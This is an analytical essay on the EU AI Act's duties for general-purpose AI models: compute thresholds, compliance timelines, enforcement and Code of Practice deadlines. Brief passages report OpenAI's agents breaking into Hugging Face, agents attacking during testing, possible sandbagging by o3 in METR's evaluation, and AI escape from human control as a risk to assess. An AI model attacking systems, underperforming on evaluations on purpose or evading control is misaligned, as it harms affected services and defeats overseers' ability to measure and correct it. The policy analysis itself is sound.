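Compute predicts capability best when developers train their models in similar ways, which they no longer do. Hacker and colleagues note that progress in reinforcement learning and efficiency had undermined the compute threshold before the rules were fully in use.

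DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, illustrates the efficiency problem. Its developer reported 671 billion parameters, but the model uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B. The Act therefore presumes that Llama has high-impact capabilities but does not presume the same of DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3 did better on most benchmarks in its developer's own tests.

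In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many problems and then adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed. The compute used for this counts towards the legal threshold because it improves the model before release, but a provider that applies the formula only to its original training text will miss it. The larger difficulty is that compute used to practise mathematics or programming can improve those skills far more than the same compute used on general text, so two models with the same total may have very different abilities. A developer can also continue this training for months, so a model may pass the threshold long after its first release.

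Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent". The student can acquire much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer must count the compute used to generate private training data with the parent, but not the compute used to train the parent. A developer might spend 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a parent and 10^24 on a student, and then sell only the student. But the Commission says that distillation makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins, so it could perhaps treat the two as one model when the same company made both.

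There are practical reasons to leave out the parent's training compute. The student's developer may not know how much another company used, and counting all of it for every student would bring very small models into the systemic-risk class. But the exclusion leaves out the compute that gave the student its abilities.

Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it do more computation before it answers. It might work through a problem at length, or produce several answers and choose the best one. This computation doesn't add to the training total. A customer who pays for more of it may get considerably better results from a model below the threshold than from a larger one that answers at once. The Commission can consider these gains when it assesses a rebuttal or a designation, but they don't affect the presumption.

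### The dispute over changing the threshold

By mid-2025 several governments and researchers agreed that the threshold was out of date. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist prominent in the debate on AI risk, supported revising it and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 already contains a brief right of rebuttal, so they presumably wanted a fuller procedure.

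The two positions are only partly compatible. A higher threshold exempts every model below it, including any that turn out to be dangerous. A rebuttal procedure is safer because someone reviews the evidence before each model is exempted, but it takes more work from both the provider and the AI Office.

The Commission planned to brief member states' representatives at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the matter separate from the wider reform of EU digital rules, since it can change the threshold by delegated act. A review was still on its agenda in February 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which describes an internal Commission note. In the same note, work on the criteria for systemic risk was listed as a lower priority. This is a strange order, because better criteria would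 make the Commission less dependent on the threshold.

Experts and EU governments had urged a change, but the Commission had still not committed to one by April 2026, Bertuzzi reported. The official text of the EU AI Act as of 27 July 2026, which includes the Omnibus amendments, keeps the Article 51 threshold at 10^25, a figure that dates from 2023. That threshold still applied when the Commission's power to fine providers began six days later.

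There is a case for this caution. A company starting a training run needs to know which rules will apply when it finishes, and that would be hard to predict if the threshold rose fivefold every year. Raising the threshold would also release companies that have already paid for compliance, and the Commission might later have to bring some of them back under the rules. These are reasons to change the threshold rarely and with notice, but they don't explain why the Commission, a year after planning to brief the member states, had neither raised it nor published reasons for keeping it.

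### ESM3 as a test of designation from below

A model can be well below the threshold and still cause concern because of what it specialises in. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines one such case, ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. A researcher gives a model partial information about a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. ESM3's developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the smallest version for download but provides the two larger ones only through its own service, which has safety filters.

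Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 might make four of them easier. They think the developer should have to assess and reduce that risk, but conclude that the Act, as the Commission currently interprets it, doesn't require this.

The main obstacle to designating ESM3 is the kind of model it is, rather than its compute. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and its indicator for identifying them covers only models that produce language, images or video, whereas ESM3 works with proteins. Qureshi and colleagues think ESM3 is close to one of the Commission's examples of models outside the rules, which is built to model physical systems.

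They also find support for the opposite reading. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data without human labelling, should count as general, and the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output the Commission may consider. It also refers to thresholds for each type of model, so the Commission could arguably compare ESM3 with other protein models rather than with chatbots. The drafters seem unlikely to have mentioned biological sequences if they meant to exclude every model that works with them.

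Qureshi and colleagues report that the smallest version used 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP and trained on 771 billion tokens. But that version has 1.4 billion parameters, for which the Commission's formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, some 160 times less. The published figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. If the figure does belong to the largest version, the smallest, which anyone can download, falls below even the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission starts to presume that a model is general-purpose. That would make designation harder to justify under the guidelines, and would also show how little compute a specialised model may need.

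The danger ESM3 poses remains uncertain. The researchers rated the seven steps using their own judgement of the model's documentation, without running experiments, and they cite other work finding that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk. An attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and considerable skill.

Even so, if someone did show that a protein model was dangerous, the Commission would have to argue that a model which handles only proteins is general-purpose in order to designate it, although its own guidelines suggest otherwise. The developer could then challenge the decision in court. Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and would also have the Commission revise its guidelines, which it can do alone. It would be more secure to amend the Act so that the Commission could designate a model under Annex XIII whether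 or not it is general-purpose, but that requires the full legislative procedure.

### Is there a better test than compute?

The best argument for compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. Companies reserve chips and plan large runs months in advance, so they know roughly how much compute they will use. An official can check the developer's figure against hardware records without testing the model. The European Commission considers a compute threshold "the most suitable approach at present" but has left open the use of benchmarks later.

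Compute can also serve as a first filter for deciding which developers the AI Office should examine, with rebuttal and designation correcting mistakes in either direction. This defence of the compute test is stronger for models above the threshold, because their providers must provide information. Below the threshold, the Commission has to find models itself, and it may have little information to work with if it keeps to its narrow reading of the duty to notify. A low threshold with easy rebuttal would probably miss fewer models that carry systemic risk than a high threshold with rare designations, but the AI Office would have more cases to review.

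Capability tests would come much closer to measuring what the law is about. They would cover an efficient model such as DeepSeek-V3 and exclude an inefficient one. But a developer can run them only once it has a model to test, and according to Recital 111, people may understand the full range of a model's abilities only after its release. Results also vary with the testers' effort and the tools they give the model, so a developer that wants to avoid the heavier duties has a reason to test less thoroughly. The Commission says that external evaluation is still a developing field and that evaluators' methods may at first be inconsistent.

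A fixed test score would also become outdated, but it would remain more useful than a compute threshold. If the law set the score at the level of a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, the standard would still mean the same thing after training became cheaper. If the score instead marked only which models rank among the best, the regulator would have to update it with every new generation.

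Counting users would address the objection that the Act neglects reach. Hacker and colleagues warn that a compute threshold may overlook smaller systems embedded in critical infrastructure, while it catches large models that few people depend on. But users are hard to count. A developer that sells access to a bank knows it has one business customer, but may not know how many people use the bank's chatbot, and nobody can reliably count the users of a model that anyone may download and copy. A user count would work better as an additional way to classify a model as a systemic risk, aimed at ordinary faults that spread through many products. Annex XIII already provides a starting point for this.

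A threshold based on a developer's revenue or research spending would apply to the company rather than to a single model. Accountants can audit both, and a company couldn't avoid the threshold by distilling a large model into a small one or by moving compute from training to run time. Research spending would also include the cost of failed experiments and parent models, which the compute total leaves out. Revenue is the weaker measure, because a new company may train a very capable model before it sells anything. Either threshold would exempt most small firms, which would please the governments that want a higher compute threshold. But it would also exempt a small laboratory that releases a specialised model like ESM3, unless the law allowed models to be designated for their danger alone.

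## How long were companies given to comply with the EU rules, and what happened in that time?

Developers of general-purpose models had one year between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of their duties, then a second year in which the European Commission could not fine them. The table counts from the political agreement of 9 December 2023, because from then on companies knew that these duties were coming and roughly what they would require.

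| Date | Stage | Time since the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and the Council reach a political agreement | – |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | nearly 8 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models | nearly 20 months |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties and impose fines | nearly 32 months |
| 2 August 2027 | Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must comply | nearly 44 months |

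Companies have until 2027 to bring older models into compliance, so a company can owe every duty for its newest model and none yet for an earlier one it still sells. As Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out, judging whether a company is in breach requires looking at the model's release date and type, not only at who made it.

Developers replace these models within months, so many will probably have few users left when the two-year transition ends in August 2027. The Commission also treats all versions from one large pre-training run as a single model, so a developer could arguably keep updating a model from early 2025 and still claim the August 2027 deadline.

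### How a year became three weeks

The Act doesn't specify which tests providers of systemic-risk models must run or how low a risk must be. Legislators left such details to the Code of Practice, which had to be ready by 2 May 2025. The Commission published it on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began.

The guidelines on who counts as a provider came even later, on 18 July, which left companies 15 days to comply. On 24 July, the Commission presented the form every provider must use to summarise its training data, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes template for suppliers of general AI models*. Companies then had nine days to fill it in for any new model.

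Under the original schedule, companies would have had only three months of the year to adapt to the final Code, the 92 days from 2 May to 2 August. The Code was published 69 days late, which left them 23 days.

Complying within 23 days was less difficult for large developers than it sounds, however. The text of the Act had been final since mid-2024, and three drafts of the Code appeared between November 2024 and March 2025, so a company that followed the drafting knew most of what was coming. Several of the biggest developers also had their own safety policies covering some of the same risks.

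Smaller firms had more reason to complain. Until 18 July, a firm that had retrained another company's model had only the Commission's April consultation as a guide to whether it would count as a provider. The training-data form was also awkward, because a developer that hadn't kept good records during training couldn't reconstruct them in nine days.

The Commission wasn't ready to enforce the rules either, and needed the second year to prepare. In March 2026 it published a draft procedure for enforcement cases against providers of general-purpose AI. Comments were open from 12 March to 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), which left less than four months to settle the final text before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The scientific panel of 60 experts had only "recently held its first meeting"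 when enforcement started, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### The call to "stop the clock"

On 3 July 2025, with the Code two months overdue, the heads of more than 40 European companies published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the model developer Mistral. They complained that EU rules were unclear and overlapping, and wanted the pause to cover both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause the month before.

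The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that there would be no pause and no grace period.

In practice, companies had something close to a grace period, because the Commission could not yet fine model developers. The Commission also said it would treat signatories of the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not implemented every commitment on the first day. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" during the year, in which the AI Office received information from providers and pressed them to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and planned to continue them after August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler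 recalls the approach before August 2026 as very cooperative. His law firm represents providers before the AI Office, so he saw it from the companies' side.

The duties therefore applied during that year, but the Commission had to rely on persuasion to get companies to comply. This probably made little difference to companies that meant to comply anyway. Others could ignore the AI Office for twelve months, although their conduct might count against them later.

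### Who signed the Code

Most of the large developers signed the Code. Arab48 reports that the Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Amazon was also on the first version of the list, published at the start of August 2025. Mistral signed within weeks of asking for a two-year pause. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code might slow the development of AI in Europe.

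Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote on 18 July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond what the Act requires. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said the rest would harm innovation and the copyright rules were excessive. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

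Meta must now show in some other way that it complies with all its duties, and xAI must do so for transparency and copyright. Although xAI was reluctant, it accepted the safety chapter, which contains the heavier duties. Copyright was harder to agree on, and a year later most of the companies that received formal questions from the Commission were asked about it.

### Why the high-risk dates moved

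The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day the Commission's power to fine model developers began. On 19 November 2025, four and a half months after ruling out a pause, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

The Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the reasons for the delay in its recitals. Technical standards were late, as was other guidance that companies might have used instead. Member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies and the bodies that would check their products. Keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs so much that the legislators considered it no longer justified.

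Systems that are high-risk because of their use now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, sixteen months longer than before. AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, an extension of twelve months.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written during the negotiations, describes the Commission's original plan for a delay that depended on whether the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date. The plan would have guaranteed companies some time with the finished standards before they had to comply, but it would also have left them unsure of the date and given the people writing the standards some control over it. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

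The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules only six days before they were due to apply. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council followed on 29 June. The text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. An EU regulation normally takes effect twenty days after publication, which would have been 13 August, eleven days too late. The legislators therefore shortened the wait to three days, and the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July.

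For more than eight months, companies had to prepare for an August 2026 deadline that was probably going to change but legally had not. Firms that sensibly prepared for that date spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that gambled on a delay avoided that early expense.

### Why the general-purpose dates stayed

None of the Omnibus's recitals explains why legislators left the dates for general-purpose models alone, so the reasons have to be inferred.

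The simplest explanation for why the Commission didn't propose postponing enforcement is that the duties had already applied to new models for three and a half months when it made its proposal. The power to enforce them was due to come next. Postponing it would have meant telling companies they could keep breaking rules already in force without risking a fine, which is much harder to defend than giving them longer to prepare for rules that haven't started.

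The reasons for delaying the high-risk rules also did not apply well to model developers. Developers lacked finished standards too, but they had the Code. The Code is weaker than a standard because following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the law, as the European Union notes in recital 41. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate, and one had been available for four months by November 2025. They also did not have to wait for 27 member states to appoint authorities, because the AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models.

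Political pressure was probably weaker as well. Most of the companies behind the open letter buy AI models or build products with them, and Mistral was unusual among them in developing its own large models. The high-risk delay gave companies like Airbus much of what they wanted. Most developers of the largest models are American, and nearly all of them had already signed the Code.

### The first use of the new powers

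Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a provider to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases, it can make a provider withdraw a model from the market. It started by sending companies requests for information, the mildest of these powers.

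Accounts differ on when the Commission used its powers to request information from AI developers. Mätzler gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Commission had used its powers "this week" in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. Mondaq's date probably comes from her LinkedIn post about the requests, which she made that weekend, on 29 or 30 August. The Commission's public confirmation on 1 September does not appear to settle the exact day, but 24 August is consistent with the other evidence.

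It is not clear exactly how many companies the Commission wrote to. On 1 September it said it had written to more than 30, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). A spokesman had told Borak (2026), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about twenty others had received questions about copyright, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

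Euractiv and Mondaq, however, report that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions alone. These accounts would be consistent if every company received those questions and about ten also received the ones on safety. Mätzler supports this reading, writing that providers of systemic-risk models got "additional questions". The total of more than 30 comes from the Commission and seems reliable, but it is unclear how many companies received both sets.

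On safety, the Commission asked developers how they protect their models, and the buildings and machines that hold them, against theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model once the public is using it. Virkkunen said the Commission hadn't written to every developer, since it had already been in close contact with some of them for months.

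The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered the AI Office's earlier informal questions. Euractiv had found that many developers published only a vague summary or none.

A request for information is a preliminary step and does not mean that the Commission has found a breach. According to Mondaq, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline in each request, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for not replying.

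The Commission did not publish the recipients' names. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026), Virkkunen confirmed in October that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that by 9 November the companies had replied, and the AI Office was studying their answers and had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' attacks during testing. Virkkunen still called a formal investigation a possibility.

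Three weeks is quick for a regulator with new powers, and the year of dialogues must have helped, because the AI Office already knew which companies had been uncooperative. But the speed is little evidence of whether the companies comply. Judging that requires answers that the Commission has not made public.

### Did companies need more time?

When legislators moved the high-risk dates, they accepted that a company cannot design a testing programme around an unfinished document. Companies did not cause the delay in the guidance, but those that start too early may have to redo their work once it arrives, and those that wait may have only three weeks to do the work.

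Guidance was still missing after the duties began. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the Commission sent companies instructions on how to do an external evaluation along with its August 2026 requests. She said the models had become so advanced that evaluating them was getting harder and needed more expertise and time. By then, developers of systemic-risk models had been required to evaluate them for more than a year.

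Small firms also complain that much of the cost of compliance is the same for a company with 20 employees as for one with 20,000, because each has to read the same guidelines and fill in the same form. To account for this, the Omnibus extends the Act's concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones that are still growing. The problem is greater for the basic duties, which start at 10^23 FLOP, because very few small firms can afford to train a model above 10^25 FLOP, where the heaviest duties start.

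Companies also warned that short deadlines produce rushed paperwork, but a longer phase-in would probably not have persuaded those that were unwilling to describe their training data. The Commission published the form for training-data summaries nine days before the duty to provide them began, and many summaries were poor or missing. Thirteen months is enough time to fill in a form, but when the Commission sent its copyright requests thirteen months after publishing this one, it still found a long list of companies that had not used it. Some of them may have had only older models, for which no summary is due until August 2027.

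The argument for shorter compliance periods is that things can go wrong while everyone prepares. In mid-July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Commission couldn't use its formal powers until 2 August. The duty to report serious incidents already applied, and nobody can show that earlier powers would have prevented the attack. But they would have let the Commission demand answers within days and back the demand with a fine.

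Long compliance periods can also reward delay. Companies that had not prepared for the high-risk rules gained most from the Omnibus, which gives companies less reason to prepare early for the next deadline. Industry experts also sit on the committees that write the standards, so some of the people who could finish the standards sooner work for companies that benefit from delay. There is no evidence that anyone stalled on purpose. Still, companies have less to lose from late standards if a rule postpones their duties whenever that happens.

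The Omnibus adds another such incentive. If a company lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling others of the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A longer phase-in therefore also leaves more products exempt after it ends. The transition for general-purpose models is stricter because it has an end date, although that date is two years after the duties start.

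How much time is reasonable depends mostly on how clear the duty is. The Omnibus gave companies with generative systems already on the market four more months to start marking generated text, images or sound as artificial. Four months may be plenty for such a well-defined technical task. Assessing whether a model could escape human control is much vaguer, and delaying the duties by a year would not have helped much unless someone had used the time to work out what a good assessment looks like. For general-purpose models, the evidence supports publishing guidance earlier over starting the duties later. The large developers coped with 23 days, and the companies that failed to publish summaries had enough time to do so.

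### How far the models moved in 32 months

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, times how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks. It then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this the model's 50% time horizon.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was still one of the leading models when Parliament and the Council reached their agreement that December. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, three months before the Commission could impose fines, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its time horizon was at least 16 hours, more than 270 times as long as GPT-4's.

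The newer figure is only a lower limit, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The GPT-4 figure comes from a table that METR published before a March 2026 correction, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, but an error of that size hardly matters beside a 270-fold increase. A bigger limitation is that most of the tasks involve software and have clear answers, so the horizon is a much weaker guide to ability in persuasion or biology. A model with a 16-hour horizon also fails half the time on tasks of that length, which makes it useless for many jobs without supervision.

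GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began, and its time horizon in METR's January table was 214 minutes. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of about 60 between the political agreement and the start of the duties, and by a further factor of at least 4.5 before the first possible fine. In hours, the second increase was larger, at more than twelve compared with three and a half.

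The Act's general duties have held up better than its compute threshold. A duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies to a program that works alone for a day as well as to a chatbot that answers one question. The Code, which explains these duties, could go out of date sooner. The drafters finished it a month before GPT-5 appeared, and it was almost thirteen months old on the first day the Commission could fine anyone for breaching the duties.

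On this evidence, the 20 months before the duties began left a larger gap than the year without fines. During that year, providers of new systemic-risk models already had to evaluate them and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A developer that released such a model in early 2025 will have neither duty for that model under the Act until August 2027.

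## Do the recurring deadlines fit the pace of model releases?

The duties in Article 55 of the AI Act apply to a new systemic-risk model with no phase-in period, and most of them start again with the next model. A company that releases a new model every few weeks therefore has to fit its testing and paperwork into those weeks.

### What Article 55 requires

The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* lists four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". It must also protect the model and the buildings and machines that hold it against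 attack.

Article 52 sets the two-week limit for notifying the Commission, and most of the other specific deadlines come from the Code of Practice. Article 55 does not set deadlines in days. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* divides the work into ten commitments, and most of it is organized around two documents.

The first document is a framework for the whole company. It sets out how the company assesses systemic risks, which capability levels would make each risk worse, and what protections each level would require. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level it has reached so far.

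The second is a Model Report, which applies the framework to a particular model. It contains the test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. It must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. The company can go without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. After release, the company must monitor how people use the model and give outside researchers free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

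The company's cybersecurity plans must cover at least non-government attackers. The Code describes these attackers as a group roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. That description may soon be outdated if AI agents make such attacks cheaper. The Code also exempts a model from its security measures once anyone can download a more capable model, since there is less reason to steal the weaker one. Article 55 contains no such exemption.

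### The time limits

The table gives the limits for a company that has signed the chapter.

| Event | What the company must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes the compute threshold, or the company learns that it will | Notify the Commission | Two weeks |
| The company has notified the Commission | Approve its framework | Four weeks, and at least two weeks before release |
| The company approves or changes its framework | Give the AI Office the text | Five business days |
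| Release | Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| The model remains among the company's most capable | Update the Model Report | At least every six months |
| The framework is in use | Check that it is adequate and that staff follow it | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason for doubt |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Send an initial report | Two days |
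| Serious cybersecurity breach | Send an initial report | Five days |
| Death of a person | Send an initial report | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law | Send an initial report | 15 days |
| The incident remains unresolved | Send a further report | At least every four weeks |
| The company has resolved the incident | Send a final report | 60 days |

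The deadline for an initial incident report is counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. The initial report covers basic facts, such as the dates, the harm and the company's response. The company can submit its analysis of the cause later.

A company in a hurry to release a model can take 15 extra business days to submit its Model Report, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime it sends an interim report that explains why it thinks the risks are acceptable and describes any major change in them, but leaves out most of the evidence. People may therefore be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the test results behind the company's conclusion.

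### Five Anthropic releases in 2026

Anthropic, which has signed the Code, released at least five large models between February and September 2026. The next table applies the Code's limits to them, on the assumption that Anthropic released each model in the EU on the date shown and that each needed its own full assessment. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, so the table counts back that far from each release, ignoring public holidays. The dates show what the Code would allow, not when Anthropic tested or reported anything.

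| Model | Release | Days since the previous model in the table | Latest start for 20 business days of testing | Last day for a delayed Model Report | Six-month update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | – | 8 January | 26 February | 5 August |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 124 | 12 May | 30 June | 9 December |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 45 | 26 June | 14 August | 24 January 2027 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 39 | 4 August | 22 September | 1 March 2027 |
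| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 21 | 25 August | 13 October | 22 March 2027 |

From June onwards, work on each model overlaps with work on the next. Testing of Opus 5.5 had to start a week before Fable 5.1 came out, so Anthropic would have been testing both models that week. If it had used all 15 extra days for Fable 5.1, the AI Office would have received the full report on that model when Opus 5.5 was already on sale.

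The six-month updates hardly matter when a company releases models this quickly. By 5 August, when the first update for Opus 4.6 would have been due, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Opus 5. The duty covers only a company's most capable models, so it probably no longer applied to Opus 4.6. The update for Fable 5 is due on 9 December, more than three months after Fable 5.1 appeared. A company can also skip an update if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. The six-month limit therefore mainly affects companies that release new models slowly. For Anthropic, the report on each new release largely serves the same purpose as the updates.

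The framework causes less repetition because one document can cover all five models. Deadlines for incident reports depend on the incident rather than on model releases. Suppose Anthropic had learned on 1 July that someone had used Fable 5 in a serious cyberattack. Its initial report would have been due by 6 July and the next one by 3 August. If it had resolved the matter on 1 September, the final report would have been due by 31 October, after three more releases. This delay does little harm because the report on Fable 5 would still be useful when Opus 5.5 is on sale, especially if the two models share a weakness.

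### When an update needs a new assessment

If Fable 5.1 came from the same large pre-training run as Fable 5, the Commission treats the two as one model, so Anthropic didn't have to submit a second notification. But that wouldn't have exempted Anthropic from a new assessment, because the Code applies a different test.

Under the Code, a company must update its Model Report when something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. This could happen because the company trained the model further, connected it to new tools, or let it use more computation for each answer. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before offering the changed model to customers. It can keep any parts of the old assessment that still apply.

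Events elsewhere, such as a serious incident involving a competitor's similar model or the invention of a much better test, can also make an update necessary. The company then has only to act "within a reasonable amount of time". This limit, the vaguest in the chapter, applies when a company learns that a model already in use may be more dangerous than it thought, while routine updates have a firmer deadline.

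### When a model counts as similar to an older one

The Code reduces the work for a model that is no riskier than one the company has already dealt with, which it calls a "safe reference model". The company must show that:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher on short tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk;
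- it knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model could count as similar for manipulation but not for cyber offence. If it counts as similar for a risk, the company does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If it counts as similar for every risk, the company does not have to make the six-monthly updates either. The company still has to write a Model Report and justify the comparison in it.

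These rules suit a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. They help much less with a new flagship, which a company usually releases because it scores higher. Most of the five Anthropic releases probably needed outside evaluation for at least some risks.

A company can use a reference model that was never assessed under the Code if the model was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 and the company has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception will matter less over time, since few new models will be as weak as those of early 2025.

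Small increases are more of a problem. The Code doesn't clearly stop a company from comparing each new model only with the one before it, so a series of minor increases could add up to a large one. The AI Office could notice this from the justifications in the reports, but only if somebody reads them in sequence.

The company may also discover that its reference model wasn't safe. It then has six months to find another suitable reference or do the work it skipped. Anthropic released four of the five models above in less than four months. Six months is generous when people are already using the model and the company exempted it from outside testing based on a comparison the company no longer trusts.

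### What seven weeks at the top means

Epoch AI found that the leading model on its capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks, keeps its place for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, the leader might change about 15 times during the two-year transition before the rules fully cover older models.

This calculation is rough, because a few models with very long leads would reduce the number of changes. It shows that the transition is long compared with the time a leading model stays ahead, but not that the rules miss the best models, since competitors have overtaken most of the models that still have until 2027 to comply. A change of leader also doesn't show how much more capable the new leader is, or whether anyone has stopped using the old one.

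The same calculation is more useful for the recurring deadlines. The leading model would change almost four times in six months, and about seven times in the 12 months between framework checks. The three-week delay for a Model Report is less than half as long as a typical lead. Outside evaluation takes eight weeks if a company advertises for evaluators for 20 business days, as the Code suggests, and then gives them 20 business days to test the model. A company that wants to release a new leading model every seven weeks therefore can't start a new search each time, and needs evaluators it can call on regularly.

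### How long a proper evaluation takes

The Code's 20 business days have to cover designing or adapting the tests, fixing errors in them, running them and analysing the results. That may be enough to repeat automated tests on a new version, but probably not to study whether people with a model's help do better at a dangerous task than people without it. Such a study, which is one of the methods the Code lists, requires researchers to recruit participants, train them and wait for them to finish.

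Testing also takes longer as models improve. METR's current tasks give reliable measurements only up to 16 hours, or two working days for a skilled person. Measuring longer time horizons requires longer tasks, and somebody has to do them first to find out how long they take. A 160-hour task would take one person 20 eight-hour days, as long as the Code's whole testing period. Evaluators can prepare such tasks before they receive a model, but they must guess what the model will be able to do.

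More time wouldn't solve every problem. In its early evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2026), meaning that o3 could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing. METR also had little of the information it needed to interpret the results. Outside evaluators usually see only a model's answers, not the calculations behind them, so another month of the same access would have produced more answers but not the missing information. Under the Code, evaluators should get deeper access "as appropriate", which leaves the first decision to the company.

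It is also unclear when a company has tested enough. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that no major set of AI rules puts a number on acceptable risk. It contrasts this with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour of operation. It also cites research in which small changes to the form of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time.

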